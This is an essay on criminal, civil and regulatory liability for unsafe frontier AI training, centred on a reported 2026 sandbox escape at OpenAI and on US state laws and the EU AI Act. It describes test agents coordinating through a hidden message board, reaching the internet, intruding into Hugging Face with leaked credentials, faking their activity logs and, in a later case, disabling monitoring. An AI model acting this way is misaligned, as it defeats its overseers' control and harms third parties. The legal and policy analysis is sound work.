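# Criminal, Civil and Professional Liability for Unsafe AI Training Where No Binding Rule Applies

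## Unsafe training, voluntary commitments and the basic kinds of liability

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, take some of their largest risks before release, when they train a model for months, test it for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and use it inside the company. Unsafe training means doing any of this with an unreleased model without adequate precautions against its known dangers. Few laws address it directly. California has a dedicated statute for frontier AI development, SB 53, and a few other jurisdictions have something similar. But most of what developers have undertaken to do consists of voluntary commitments, which are public safety promises that no law required them to make.

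A developer that breaks such a promise may still face older, more general laws, including those on consumer protection, fraud, negligence, computer crime, endangerment and professional discipline. Nobody wrote these laws for AI training, and each covers only some of the conduct. The best test case so far is from July 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) got out of a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

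### Harm before release

Product safety law mostly starts to apply when something goes on sale, because there are then buyers to protect and a product that a regulator can inspect or recall. An unreleased model has no buyers, and often nobody outside the company knows it exists. If it does damage during a test, the victim is likely to be someone who never used it, such as the owner of a server.

Release still triggers most government checks on AI. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order seeking voluntary review of advanced models before release. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the final text gave the government 30 days for the review, down from 90 in an earlier version. The White House then declined to publish the review framework, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model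 evaluation framework* (2026). These checks would not have covered the model that did most of the damage in July, because OpenAI built it as a research prototype and never intended to release it.

Reporting duties have a similar gap. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 requires developers to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes safety evaluations like those OpenAI was running. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena concluding that arguably none of the new state statutes required a report.

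There is a decent argument for treating tests leniently. The public wants developers to find out what a model can do before they release it, and the only way to learn whether a model can hack is to let it try with the safety filters off. A rule that punished dangerous tests might just lead to fewer tests. This seems right as a defense of removing the filters, but it is a much weaker excuse for poor isolation, since removing the filters is what makes isolation important.

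### What developers have promised, and in what form

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House, the first large set of such pledges. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model do harm to find its weaknesses), protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reporting publicly on safety. They covered only models more powerful than those that already existed, and the companies said they intended to follow them until regulation on the same issues came into force. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) presented them as a first step towards binding obligations.

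Nobody set up a way to check whether the companies complied, and there was no penalty if they didn't. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using what each had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI came top with 83%, Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. On the security of model weights the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so some companies may have kept the promise without saying so. The wording is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to take a company to court. One pledge commits companies "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it's hard to imagine proving a breach of that.

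At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, the major US developers made a more specific promise to each maintain and follow a safety framework, a published document in which a developer says which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. These are company policies, so the developer sets the thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them and can rewrite the document when it likes.

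By 2026 several developers had loosened their frameworks or found ways round them. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, went through four cases, drawing on the tracking work of a watchdog, the Midas Project:

- Anthropic's policy had said that if a model reached a given capability, the company would put a given safeguard in place or pause. In February 2026 version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had actually made unreasonable calls. To comply with SB 53 Anthropic had by then published a separate and thinner document, with no binding safeguards.
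- xAI had ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark for honesty. A week later it released one that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model.
- OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity. Critics read the Preparedness Framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.
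- Google released an upgraded reasoning mode and, when asked for new risk evaluations, pointed to those of an earlier model. It later said it had run additional ones.

The evidence is stronger for Anthropic and xAI than for OpenAI and Google. Anthropic changed the text of its policy in public, and xAI's defence accepted the score. The OpenAI and Google cases each depend on how to read a document that nobody outside the company has authority to interpret. The broad pattern has other support, though. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

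The newest American commitment is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" of 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with executives of six companies: Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang), OpenAI (Greg Brockman) and xAI (Elon Musk). He posted the text on social media, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the commitment's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment" and ensure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". It is also to give an internal team the power to check that these controls work, bring in an independent external auditor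 or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the other three layers.

That committee receives the reports from both the internal teams and the auditors. The four layers create no duty to report to the government or the public. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to have held a first board review by then. The pledges remain voluntary and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. In the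 same week several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, signed ten "Dumfries House Principles" in Britain (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

Legally, all of these commitments are statements. None is a statute or a licence condition, and none looks much like a contract, because the companies received nothing definite in exchange. They can still have legal effects. A promise that was misleading when the company made it, or became so later, may count as deception or fraud. In a negligence case, a framework is decent evidence of which precautions the developer thought necessary. A statute can also require a company to follow whatever framework it has published, as SB 53 does. Because the accord explicitly mentions training and hacking, it gives a future plaintiff more to rely on than the 2023 pledges did, even though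 nobody can enforce the accord itself.

### Who brings a case, and what they have to prove

The same conduct can lead to four kinds of proceeding, and a company can face more than one of them at once.

| Kind of liability | Who brings it | Burden of proof | Typical sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | A public prosecutor | Beyond reasonable doubt | Fines; prison for individuals; supervised probation for companies |
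| Civil wrong | The injured person or company; for some wrongs, the state | More likely than not | Damages; a court order to stop |
| Regulatory penalty | An agency or attorney general | Usually more likely than not | Civil fines; orders to change practices |
| Professional discipline | A licensing board or professional body | Varies: more likely than not, or the stricter "clear and convincing evidence" | Reprimand; suspension; loss of the licence |

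"More likely than not" means anything over 50%. "Beyond reasonable doubt" has no agreed number but is far higher, so evidence that wins a civil case can easily fail in a criminal one. The prosecution or plaintiff normally has the burden of proof, which is hard to meet when the developer holds nearly all the evidence. Legislatures sometimes shift this burden to the defendant. Under the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, once the prosecution proves that someone associated with a large organisation committed fraud to benefit it, the organisation must prove that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

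Another weakness of civil law is that it usually needs a willing plaintiff. Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, which Slabe considers rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. He also argues that damages only move money between two parties, whereas a conviction publicly condemns the conduct and can come with an order to rebuild the company's safety programme under supervision. He concedes that convictions of companies for such offences are rare. Regulators don't have to wait for the victim to sue. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI under its consumer protection laws on 24 August 2026, and California's attorney general served his own subpoena about five weeks later.

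### The ladder of fault

Liability also depends on the defendant's state of mind. Criminal lawyers call the state of mind that a crime requires its mens rea. The usual rungs, from the most blameworthy down, are easiest to see with someone who keeps a tiger:

- Intention: the keeper opens the cage so that the tiger will attack a rival.
- Knowledge: the keeper only wants to move the tiger quickly, but leads it through a packed courtyard, practically certain that it will hurt someone.
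- Recklessness: the keeper sees that the latch is cracked, realises that the tiger might get out, and lets visitors in anyway. In legal terms he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk.
- Negligence: the keeper never looks at the latch. A reasonable keeper would have, so it doesn't matter that this one noticed nothing.
- Strict liability: the keeper inspects the latch every day, and the tiger escapes through a fault that no inspection could have found. He still pays.

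Serious crimes generally require recklessness or worse, although some, such as gross negligence manslaughter in England, can be committed through extreme carelessness. Ordinary negligence is mainly a matter for civil law. Civil law also imposes strict liability for wild animals and abnormally dangerous activities, and the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed extending it to frontier AI development. Slabe notes that the US Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties.

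For AI developers, the important distinction is between recklessness and negligence, because most crimes require at least recklessness. A case involves recklessness if someone noticed the risk and went ahead anyway, so the dates on which staff noticed problems matter a great deal.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computers that were supposed to have no open route to the internet. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that stop its commercial models from doing high-risk hacking. The test also lacked the standard instructions and the automatic review of agents' actions that OpenAI's products use.

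Those omissions had a measurable effect. According to its technical report, OpenAI found after the incident that its product setup and instructions could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and that the automatic review would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI can fairly defend leaving out the classifiers, because a test with them on would have measured the wrong thing. Its defense for leaving out the review system is weaker, because a system set only to raise alarms probably would not have distorted the result.

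OpenAI's promises at that point were the 2023 pledges, the Seoul commitment and its own Preparedness Framework. The framework's application to models with strong hacking ability was already in dispute after the February release. The White House accord came two months later, so it was not among these promises.

Most of what outsiders know about who noticed what comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) and the technical report published the same day. The trouble began during training on 8 May, when an agent with an impossible task tried and failed to get forbidden internet access. By 13 May agents were leaving each other notes in an internal service that OpenAI had provided for another purpose, and by 26 May some of them had reached the internet. Around that time an internal team observed both the notes and the internet access.

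On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the alert to an ExploitGym run and recognised the improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Late on 4 July the internal service failed under the agents' traffic. The next day responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew of. Testing resumed on 7 July.

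By 8 July agents were back on the internet. Over the following days they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, using flaws in its systems and login credentials that its users had accidentally exposed. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, staff linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company announced the incident publicly on 21 July. According to Slabe, an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates frontier models, and the nonprofit Redwood Research found that around 1,200 agents had used the message board and around 700 had taken part in the attack.

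Accounts of how long the incident lasted range from hours to months, mostly because they measure different things. KQED reported more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, which describes the burst of activity Hugging Face saw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts from the missed warnings. Fortune (2026), following a conference talk by two OpenAI employees, put the origins at 7 May, a day earlier than the technical report does. According to the dates OpenAI gave in August, the misbehaviour built up over two months from 8 May, the final escape came on 8 July, the intrusion into Hugging Face ran from 10 to 13 July, and agents stayed active inside OpenAI's network until 19 July.

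Nothing in this record suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in or knew that it would happen. Negligence looks like a serious possibility, and OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Recklessness is harder to judge. Staff had seen forbidden internet access in May and knew about the message board in June, and the company restarted the same tests two days after finding that it had lost control of an internal system. Duball also relays a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months earlier while executives pressed for faster testing. However, before it restarted the tests, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found, and it says that the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or grasp the significance of the agents' communication.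 That could be true even though staff knew about the board in June, if what the responders learned on 27 June never reached those leaders. A finding of recklessness would then depend on whose knowledge counts as the company's.

The models write out their reasoning as they work, and during the attack one agent described the use of a leaked Hugging Face credential as "arguably unauthorized". Nobody seems to have read this evidence in time. It is relevant to what OpenAI could have found out by looking, although the law does not treat it as a guilty mind because an AI system isn't a legal person.

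Anthropic then reviewed its own test runs and reported three intrusions it had missed, which came from environments left unsealed because of a misunderstanding. Meta made a similar disclosure in August. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* says that by 30 September OpenAI had notified 100 third parties of misaligned activity by its models, and that reports had emerged of unauthorised access to government websites in Australia and the United States. These disclosures make it harder to accept the technical report's description of July as an "outlier scenario". Before July a developer could say, with some plausibility, that it had not foreseen an escape on this scale, although in April an Anthropic model that a researcher had challenged to break out of an isolated system had gone further than the challenge required. That defence is now extremely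 weak for any developer that runs such tests, and especially for Anthropic, whose share prospectus warned investors that its models' autonomy could increase the potential for harm.

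## What the frontier AI statutes require and leave out

Three American states have a frontier AI statute: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). All three require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which turns one kind of voluntary commitment into a legal duty. But the statutes let developers decide what to promise in the framework, and probably none of them would have required OpenAI to report the July 2026 incident.

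### Who and what the laws cover

The laws share a template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and many of their definitions match almost word for word. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Akerman, a law firm, estimates that there are perhaps a dozen.

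The laws address "catastrophic risk", which they define narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. In July OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded control, but the damage was far below that scale.

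These laws apply from the start of training, so they cover unreleased models, unlike most product safety law. The framework must address the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model evades the company's oversight. Large developers must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. This wording has a flaw that *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes in general terms: if a company has to report only the assessments it makes, and no rule sets a minimum for them, it has a reason to make fewer or worse ones.

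The three laws differ mainly in dates, deadlines, penalties and audits.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail" how it "handles" the same ten | How it "approaches" the same ten |
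| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has occurred | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has occurred |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
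| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a replacement text in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has two features that California's law lacks. It creates an office in the state's financial regulator with power to write further rules, including new reporting requirements. It also bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. This requirement falls short of a licence because the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

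Illinois has a similar filing rule, and its main addition is an independent safety audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require such audits of frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The engrossed bill, which predates the signature, also delays the framework duty until 2028.

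### How a published promise becomes binding

Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own framework probably broke no law. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and failing to comply with it is itself a violation. The attorney general does not have to show that anyone relied on the framework or was harmed, or that the company acted intentionally or recklessly. A violation is therefore much easier to prove than fraud or negligence, as long as the framework promised something definite.

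A developer's duty to follow its framework doesn't depend on how serious an incident is. If OpenAI ran its July tests in a way its framework ruled out, California could seek a penalty even though OpenAI may have had no duty to report what happened.

The obvious way for a developer to avoid liability is to promise little. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, says that the bill sets no particular standards and only makes developers explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A framework that promises to "consider appropriate mitigations" is much harder to breach than one that promises to halt testing after a sandbox escape, so the developers that promise the most face the most legal exposure. This incentive could explain why Anthropic published a thinner document for SB 53, separate from its main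 policy, but so could other motives.

This has limits. The framework has to cover all ten topics, so a developer can't leave out internal use. New York's requirement of detail may also rule out the vaguest drafting, especially if the new office writes rules about it.

A developer can also escape its framework by revising it. It can do so at any time, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute doesn't require the justification to be a good one. If a model is about to cross a threshold that would trigger expensive safeguards, the company can apparently raise the threshold, publish its reasons and continue without the safeguards. A revision presumably can't excuse an earlier breach. If the company adopts a new framework before publishing it, it is less clear which version applies in the meantime.

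Illinois's audits should make breaches easier to detect. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit and forbids either the auditor or the developer from having a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. But the auditor checks whether the developer substantially complied with the law, which mostly means whether it followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass easily.

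The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objected that no recognised standards exist for such audits and that the result could be "process for process's sake", as Akerman reports. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that a robust set of auditors is developing, including large accounting firms. The trade group seems right that recognised standards are currently lacking, but an annual audit that only compares conduct with published promises depends less on settled science than one that judges whether a model is safe.

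### The ban on false safety statements

All three laws forbid frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not mislead others about whether they follow their frameworks. These bans partly close the loophole of keeping an ambitious voluntary policy outside the statutory framework. A developer may not have to follow such a policy, but it can't falsely claim to be following it if the claim concerns catastrophic risk.

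The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". An executive who believes the company's test environments are sealed, and says so without having checked, has acted in good faith but perhaps not reasonably. In effect, the developer is liable for careless falsehoods as well as lies. The exception was one of several late concessions to the bill's opponents, according to the committee's analysis.

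The ban on misleading people about catastrophic risk covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalty sections in all three texts mention only large developers.

A different objection came up in the discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* on the forum LessWrong. If any statement about catastrophic risk might later look misleading, a company is safest avoiding the subject. That seems plausible for interviews and blog posts, but it is less of a worry for formal documents, because a large developer has to publish a framework and, when it releases a model, summaries of its risk assessments.

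### Whether OpenAI had to report the July incident

The duty to report depends on a single definition, "critical safety incident", which is the same in all three states. Only California's law was in force in July. Arnold and Llerena went through the four categories shortly after the incident became public:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt.
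- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. This needs the casualties or the billion dollars of damage described above.
- The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI arguably did lose control, but again nobody was hurt.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This needs no injury, but it has to happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

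The question is then whether the incident meets every condition in the category for deception. Arnold and Llerena were unsure about the condition of deception itself. The agents had bypassed restrictions to cheat on a test, but in July there was no public evidence on whether they had tried to hide it. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, has since reported that METR's investigation found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks a lot like deceiving whoever monitors it, so this condition now seems considerably easier to meet.

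Published accounts disagree about the exclusion for evaluations. KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking on set tasks in a controlled environment, not deception of OpenAI or an attack on a real company. The narrower reading fits the text better, because the exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception aimed at the developer's controls. If the exclusion covered every evaluation, a developer could avoid reporting almost anything that went wrong before release.

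Arnold and Llerena consider increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, because an incident with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. One could answer that the statute's list of catastrophic scenarios includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade control, and that both occurred in July. The law gives no baseline for judging whether a risk has "materially increased", so a developer could reasonably take either view.

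California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, agreed with OpenAI. Its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke more than two weeks before OpenAI's technical report and METR's findings came out, so his statement is weak evidence of how the office would treat the full facts.

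A later episode may fit the definition better. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If that happened in ordinary internal use, the exclusion for evaluations wouldn't apply. Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI filed a report, because California exempts these reports from its public records law.

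Even a mandatory report would have given the state little information, since it needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. What the public knows about the events of July comes mostly from disclosures that companies chose to make. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the outside investigators to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and that they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how well it had responded. A regulator or plaintiff would most want to know about the safeguards and the response. Arnold and Llerena recommend making loss of control reportable even when it causes no injury, and giving agencies the power to investigate.

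### The stronger bill that California vetoed

California nearly had a broader law than SB 53. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, also written by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required annual outside audits, a way to shut a model down, and an assessment of whether a model could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure. Newsom argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". That objection can't fully explain the veto, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers only the largest models.

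SB 53 was then narrowed in the legislature. According to the committee's analysis, the bill's authors gave up independent audits from 2030, a maximum penalty of $10 million, and coverage of certain incidents that caused no actual harm. The last concession created much of the reporting gap.

Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the July incident. He is probably right, because the bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, if that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It is much less certain whether the bill would have prevented the incident. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has called for a stronger SB 53 since July, according to Mission Local. Members of Congress Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret asking Newsom for the veto, and Khanna argued that regulation belongs at the federal level.

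### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold and much larger fines. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Article 55 then requires the provider to test the model adversarially, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider can't satisfy these duties just by following a framework it wrote itself.

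The voluntary Code of Practice, from July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories write a framework, as in California, but they also agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They must send an initial report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, even if the breach injures no one. The break-in at Hugging Face fits that description far better than it fits the American definition.

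Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025. From 2 August 2026, the Act lets the European Commission fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with a turnover of $10 billion would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. The Commission's power to fine began 12 days after OpenAI announced the July incident.

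The Act is weakest on unreleased models, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If a company later releases such a model in the EU, the Commission's guidelines count its lifecycle from the start of the main training run, so the duties also cover development. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release probably falls outside the Act altogether. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the July tests, would be covered if OpenAI offered it in the EU.

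American officials might still learn something from European enforcement. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) lets the Commission share confidential information with countries that have a confidentiality agreement with it.

### Alleged violations, and the absence of a crime

The Midas Project made the first public accusation under SB 53 in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. It alleged that OpenAI had broken the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, the release that set off the dispute over the wording of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Its defence depended on the model being unable to work autonomously for long periods, but the company conceded that it had no definitive test for this and relied on proxies. The Midas Project replied that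 an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The dispute shows how much depends on who gets the benefit of an unclear framework. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and there is a good case for reading these frameworks the same way, because otherwise drafters would benefit from being vague. However, courts are reluctant to penalise anyone under a rule that gave no fair warning, though that objection is weaker than usual when the defendant wrote the rule.

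OpenAI also published its interpretation in the model's safety report. If that interpretation materially changed the framework, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the state appears not to have imposed any penalty under SB 53. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". When the state sued OpenAI on 16 November, the claims Boone describes were deception and public nuisance, which both long predate SB 53. OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major lab has identified.

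Most states have no frontier AI statute to enforce. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August that the company may have broken state and federal law, "including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes". None of the 15 came from California, New York or Illinois.

Neither the three state laws nor the EU AI Act makes unsafe training a crime. The state penalties are civil and the Commission's fines are administrative, so nobody can go to prison for breaching a framework. The state penalties are also small for the companies concerned, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer large enough to owe it.

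Victims can't sue under these laws either. The New York and Illinois laws expressly create no private right to sue, and in California only the attorney general can recover the penalty. California does let employees sue if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

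All three state laws leave other legal duties in place, so a developer that complies with its framework can still face claims under general law. Akerman considers it an open question whether a private plaintiff could use a violation of SB 315 to support a consumer protection claim. If courts allow that, a developer that breaches its framework could owe much more than the statutory penalty.

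## Deceptive practices and public nuisance

State attorneys general who want to challenge unsafe training have mostly turned to two bodies of general law, bans on deceptive business practices and the much older law of public nuisance. Deception claims concern what a developer said about safety, while nuisance claims concern the danger the developer created, regardless of what it said. Neither requires proof that the developer meant any harm.

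### What makes a practice deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, has used the same test for deception since 1983:

- **Representation.** There must be a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. If a developer advertises the monitoring on its products and doesn't mention that it tests similar models without it, the overall impression could be false even though every sentence is true.
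- **Reasonable consumer.** The statement must be likely to mislead someone who is acting reasonably. When a company addresses a particular group, such as corporate security teams, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.
- **Materiality.** The point must be likely to affect what consumers buy or how they use it. The FTC presumes that a company's express claims are material.

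The test is the claim's effect on its audience, so a company that makes a false claim breaks the law even if it sincerely believed the claim. Fraud, by contrast, requires intent. The FTC also doesn't have to show that anyone lost money. It only has to show that the claim was likely to deceive buyers about something that matters to them, so it can act before many people have relied on the claim.

An advertiser must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A developer that calls its sandboxes escape-proof without having tested them risks liability even if no agent has escaped.

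The FTC has already applied this test to claims about internal controls. In 2017 it accused Uber of deception for saying that it closely monitored employees' access to customers' personal data. According to the FTC, Uber had built an automated monitoring system but stopped using it within a year. Uber settled. A case against an AI developer that promises monitoring would be very similar, except that Uber's customers had an obvious interest in their own data. Materiality seems to be the weakest part of a deception case about training, because someone who pays for ChatGPT to help with homework may not care how OpenAI isolates its test agents. Business customers probably care more, because a company that can't contain its models in a test might not be able to contain them in a client's network.

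Only the FTC can enforce section 5, but every state has its own version. Florida's requires courts to give great weight to the FTC's interpretations. California's, the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), is broader.

### Facts, promises, opinions and boasts

Whether a safety statement can support a case depends largely on the type of statement. The examples below are invented, but developers publish similar ones.

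| Kind of statement | Example | When it is actionable |
|---|---|---|
| Present fact | "Our test agents have no route to the internet." | When it is false, or the company had no reasonable basis for it |
| Promise | "We will stop testing if an agent escapes." | When the company didn't plan to keep it, or went on advertising it after abandoning it |
| Opinion | "We believe our safeguards are adequate." | When the company doesn't believe it, or knows facts that undercut it |
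| Boast | "We are the most responsible lab in the world." | Rarely, because reasonable people don't rely on it |

Real statements can be harder to classify. OpenAI's remark that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 is an opinion, but it implies that someone checked. The pledge in the White House accord to ensure that models do not hack is a promise, and a single failure wouldn't show that the signatories were insincere in September. The case would be different if a company had set up no controls and kept citing the accord to customers.

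Safety frameworks often describe plans in the present tense. "We continuously monitor internal agents" reads as a statement of current practice, even if the drafters meant it as a goal. These sentences are a good place for a plaintiff to start because they are easy to check against logs.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. No court has yet tested these allegations.

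The deception claim concerns OpenAI's assurances about testing. According to Bonta, OpenAI repeatedly said that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to stop them breaking out. He also says that it assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. But he alleges that OpenAI removed protections during experiments, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and continued despite having evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models.

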